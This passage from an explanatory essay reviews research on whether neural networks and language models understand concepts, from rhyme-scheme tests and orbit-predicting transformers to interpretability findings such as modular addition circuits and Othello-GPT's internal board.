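| Produce an example | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Edit something so that it is or isn't an example | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

The published figure for the first task is 55%, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 100%.

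In the best-known failure, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. A person might make this mistake because they didn't know what ABAB means or had a poor ear for rhyme, but neither reason would explain all three answers.

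Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But a consistent model can still be wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time and got half of the editing tasks wrong.

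One objection is that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. A teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed this stricter test were only modestly more likely to get the next ten right. Another objection is that the tasks might be too hard for people as well. The reply to this is weaker, because it relies on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, rather than on people's scores.

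The study gives good evidence that, for these seven models, defining a concept correctly was a poor guide to using it correctly. It doesn't show that the models were only reciting definitions. A model that produces correct examples 60% of the time is doing more than that, since a random string of words is almost never a Shakespearean sonnet. All seven models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, so later models may have different error rates.

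### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws also applied to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's more general laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

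They then gave it a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points and trained the network further. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated this with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The correct formula is

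F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear at all. By contrast, when a very simple method had the true masses, positions and velocities to work from, the search found the correct law in all five samples.

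The network saw only paths, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. To make the comparison fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from every test system in the training data, so that within each system only the distance still mattered. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. The failure therefore seems real, at least for networks of this design and size.

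This result is less surprising than it sounds, because predicting an orbit doesn't require the idea of force, as Kepler's success shows. The network had all the information it needed to predict positions, but it had no abstraction that connected those positions with forces, so it had to start almost from scratch when the purpose changed.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contained plenty of physics. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The instructions said that the planet orbited a sun but not that the numbers were forces, though a physicist might have noticed that they fell in inverse proportion to the square of the distance. Most of the models' answers were poor. The experiment was small, with five solar systems,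 and it shows that the three models didn't apply Newton's law to unlabelled numbers, which they could have failed to do even if they knew the law.

The same study shows more clearly what a network can learn instead, using Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on lists of moves, and at least 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then trained one of these networks further to draw the board. The boards it drew were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right ones. The network tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same moves, which is the grouping its original task required. Similarly, the agent in the hall remembers only two of the three switches because it has not been asked about the stair lamp.

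But the networks kept more information than this purpose needed. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was trained further to say which colour had more discs on the board, and it got 96% right. An identical transformer without the earlier training got 75%. So although Vafa and colleagues' networks were poor at using the full position for new tasks, what they had learned for the old purpose still helped with some new ones.

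### Concepts, facts and principles

Researchers can look inside a network for the abstractions and links that the system definition requires. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the results of such searches into three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

The lowest level, conceptual understanding, requires what researchers call a feature, a pattern of internal activity that stands for one thing however that thing appears. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the text or image included the bridge. When researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the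 model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes. A feature like this is one of the abstractions that the system definition requires.

The second level is state-of-the-world understanding, which links features to represent facts, including facts that change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When they changed how the model represented a square, it produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

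This can be reconciled with Vafa and colleagues' results because the two findings concern different tasks. Othello-GPT used an internal board to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues' networks didn't reliably build on the full position when they had to learn something new about the game. Even Othello-GPT seems to have relied on its board less in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may have been enough.

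At the third level, principled understanding, a network stops relying on separate facts and uses a compact procedure that covers them all. The clearest example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after ten is three. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that added on a clock with 113 positions, where 100 + 20 makes 7. In training, the network saw the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

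Networks like this begin by memorising the sums they are trained on, but with longer training they can learn to do sums they have never seen. Researchers discovered this when one of them went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. A network that learns to do new sums usually also becomes simpler inside, which is what the description-length test would predict if a rule had replaced a list of memorised answers.

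Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so the count starts again by itself after a full turn. It then has to turn the final angle back into a number. In effect, it gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. The number k is the speed of the circle, meaning how many times further round each step goes than it would on the slowest circle. On a slow circle, the scores of neighbouring answers are almost equal. A fast circle separates neighbours well, but some distant answers come nearly all the way round and score almost as high as the correct one. The network solves this by adding the scores from several circles. With speeds of 1 and 14, for example, the scores are:

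| | Correct answer | One too high | Eight too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow circle (k = 1) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.903 |
| Fast circle (k = 14) | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| Both together | 2.000 | 1.710 | 1.901 |

With either circle alone, the correct answer scores less than 0.002 above the closest wrong answer, but with both circles the gap is about 0.1. Researchers checked that the network works this way by removing parts of the procedure and seeing how its answers changed. So the network has a rule that applies to sums it wasn't trained on, and there is good evidence that it uses the rule.

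A general language model does something similar. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports a study of Llama-3.1-8B by Feucht and colleagues. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It uses the same 28 artificial neurons to add ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours. The researchers had expected separate circles, one of twelve for months and one of seven for weekdays. Instead, the model uses an abstraction that nobody built in, and it serves in several contexts, much as Sánchez Guinea's idea of the number one does.

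### Fragments of understanding

Neural networks are usually messier than the ones in these examples. Freeborn thinks they often understand the things they model, but in a "fractured" way. On this hypothesis, a network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the thing it models, it doesn't explicitly derive complicated facts from simpler ones, and it only weakly unifies what it has learned.

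Freeborn uses an imaginary landscape to illustrate how networks represent things. The landscape has ripples, a central peak and a crater to one side, and a one-line formula describes it with a separate term for each feature. Freeborn trained a small network, with 697 adjustable numbers, on 262,144 points in and around this landscape. The network copied the landscape well, but did so by joining a great many flat pieces, like a dome built out of panels. You can move the crater by changing two numbers in the formula, but it isn't obvious which of the network's 697 numbers you would change to do the same.

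The hypothesis explains why some people ask how these systems could do so well without understanding anything, while others ask how they could fail so badly if they understood anything. A network made of locally reliable pieces would do well in some cases and fail badly in others. The orbit network fits this description, since its answers followed a different law of gravity in each sample of solar systems. The network that adds on a clock fits it less well, because it uses a single procedure for every sum.

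Freeborn develops the hypothesis through four examples from subjects such as geometry, algebra and games, where it's fairly clear what the network is modelling. Language models are a harder case. Freeborn thinks we would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world the language describes.

### Many mechanisms, one answer

Queloz and Beckmann agree that a single answer often comes from several mechanisms of uneven quality, but they object to the word "fractured" because it implies that something has broken. They call such systems "polyphonic" and compare a language model to a jury whose members change each day. Each new group reads the earlier jurors' notes, some expert and some foolish, and adds its own. Nobody is in charge, but the jury eventually reaches a single verdict.

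Queloz and Beckmann give the example of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither can do the sum alone, but together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Someone who found only the first mechanism might conclude that the model was guessing. Queloz and Beckmann warn against this inference, because a crude rule of thumb can be part of a reliable method.

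Having many mechanisms can also make a system more robust. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, researchers switched off a component that helps to pick the right name to complete a sentence, and components in later layers took over. Another team searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that was enough to do a task, then repeated the search while discouraging reuse of the same connections. After twenty searches, they had several sets with little overlap. So an idle mechanism doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding in that case, because the model may be using another good mechanism.

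On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when it contains mechanisms whose structure matches the subject's closely enough for the task, the case activates them, the model applies them correctly, and they control the answer. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general these mechanisms are, from the model's hold on that understanding, which depends on how reliably it uses them. A model can have deep understanding but a weak hold on it, which can look like shallow understanding from the outside.

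Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the routes of Manhattan taxis. It almost always suggested legal turns, but some of its routes required streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the network. It made errors because the step that tracks the taxi's position on the map became unreliable on long trips and detours.

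This account could excuse any failure, because one can always suppose that a reliable mechanism lost out to an unreliable one. That is worth believing only when someone finds the reliable mechanism. In one study, language models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, which is strong evidence that the models already had the ability. Nobody has offered similar evidence that the orbit network contains the law of gravity, and there is no particular reason to expect that it does, since it can predict orbits without that law.

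### When an explanation stops being evidence

If a locksmith can explain why a padlock has jammed, we normally trust them to be able to free it. The same knowledge guides how a person speaks and acts, so success at one is fairly good evidence of success at the other. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is much less safe with language models, because one set of mechanisms may produce the explanation while a completely different set does the task.

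When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one to get 95. Its ability to add wasn't connected to its ability to explain addition.

Queloz and Beckmann interpret GPT-4o's failed poem in the same way. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error, so its apparent understanding had some basis, but whatever produced those answers didn't control the writing. This reading is plausible, but they acknowledge that the behaviour alone can't show whether the right mechanism for writing the poem was missing, inactive, badly applied or outweighed.

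Good performance can also be misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it was using actors' names, some of which had appeared with praise in the training reviews and others with criticism. Swapping one name for another often reversed the model's classification.

Whether this is a defect depends partly on the definition of understanding. Under the purpose definition, a model that adds correctly has what it needs for adding, even if its explanation describes some other method. The system definition is stricter, because it requires the parts to be linked as well as good. If what a model can say about rhyme doesn't influence how it rhymes, it has two abstractions where a person has one. Queloz and Beckmann are right that several mechanisms can together make up a sound method, as they did in the addition, but in the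 poem the parts didn't work together.

People have gaps of this kind too. Most of us feel that we understand a zip or a flush toilet until somebody asks us to explain it. We can then use pen and paper to work out how the parts fit together. Some evidence suggests that models benefit from similar help. In one experiment, a model without training in step-by-step reasoning could already do the individual parts of it, such as planning, checking and going back. When a simple program chose which of these the model should do next, the model closed most of the performance gap with one that had been trained.

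### Using a map and making one

Othello-GPT keeps accurate track of the board, but Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that this doesn't settle whether it could learn another game. Two programs could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both would find the shortest way between any two places, including by routes the mapmaker never thought of. But if each program were then given a full report on six places somewhere else, saying which of the fifteen possible pairs have a path between them, one might draw the new map while the other kept the old one. No test on the first map could have told the programs apart, even if it included every possible question about that map.

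Making a map also involves several abilities, and a program may have some without the others. It might be able to adopt a new rule when someone states it but not work out the same rule from examples. It might learn from examples that a teacher has chosen but be unable to choose useful ones itself. For instance, if there are sixteen cases it could ask about, it might ask about the same case sixteen times, where a good learner would ask about each one once. It might also work out a rule one day and lose it by the next.

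Wu applies these distinctions to the systems that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. The clock-adding network has a rule it can apply to new sums. Training produced that rule, but this doesn't show that the finished network could work out a different operation from a few examples. The best evidence of making new maps comes from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of patterns, finds the rule that turns the first pattern in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new pattern. Some systems solve these puzzles by generating many small programs and checking them against the examples. Credit for the solutions belongs to the model, the search and the checking together, just as Bob's driving record belongs to Bob and his safety system.

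An agent can understand a padlock even if it can't come to understand anything else. A locksmith who lost the ability to form new memories, for example, would still understand padlocks. But Sánchez Guinea says that a system of abstractions grows and adapts, and an agent that can't revise its system will understand an object less and less well if the object changes. Success with an existing system is therefore evidence that the agent understands the object now, but only weak evidence about how well it will understand the object after a change.

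### Which objects, and on what evidence?

The systems in these studies usually meet the purpose definition for the task that they learned. They meet the system definition in some cases, in part, and the strongest evidence comes from narrow subjects:

| System and object | Has information that serves its purpose? | Has linked abstractions? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, sums on a 113-position clock | Yes | One rule covers every sum, but in a single context | Unseen sums, and removing parts of the procedure |
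| Llama-3.1-8B, addition | Yes, for the kinds of sums studied | Yes, across numbers, months, weekdays and hours | Tracing the calculation inside the model |
| Othello-GPT, positions on the board | Yes, for choosing legal moves | Yes, the squares form a board that affects its moves | Changing the internal board |
| Orbit network, planetary motion | Yes, for predicting positions | No sign of a link to force | Retraining on a new task |
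| Seven language models of 2024–25, rhyme schemes and other concepts | Usually for defining them, less often for using them | Unreliable links between defining, recognising and producing | Behaviour only |

There is also a promising case from medicine. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what other symptom to ask about in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and it suggested disturbed vision. The patient's symptoms were linked to this answer by a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that wasn't mentioned in the question. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis. A list of words that often occur together wouldn't behave like that. But this was a single question, so it is evidence that the model connected these symptoms through the disease, not that it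 understood preeclampsia in general.

Most of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from small or older systems, because the largest are too complicated to analyse completely. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if a small transformer can replace a list with a rule, a large one should be able to as well, and they cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better. This is a reason to expect more understanding in the newest systems than in the ones studied, but researchers would still need to test the newest systems on a particular object to find out whether they understand it.
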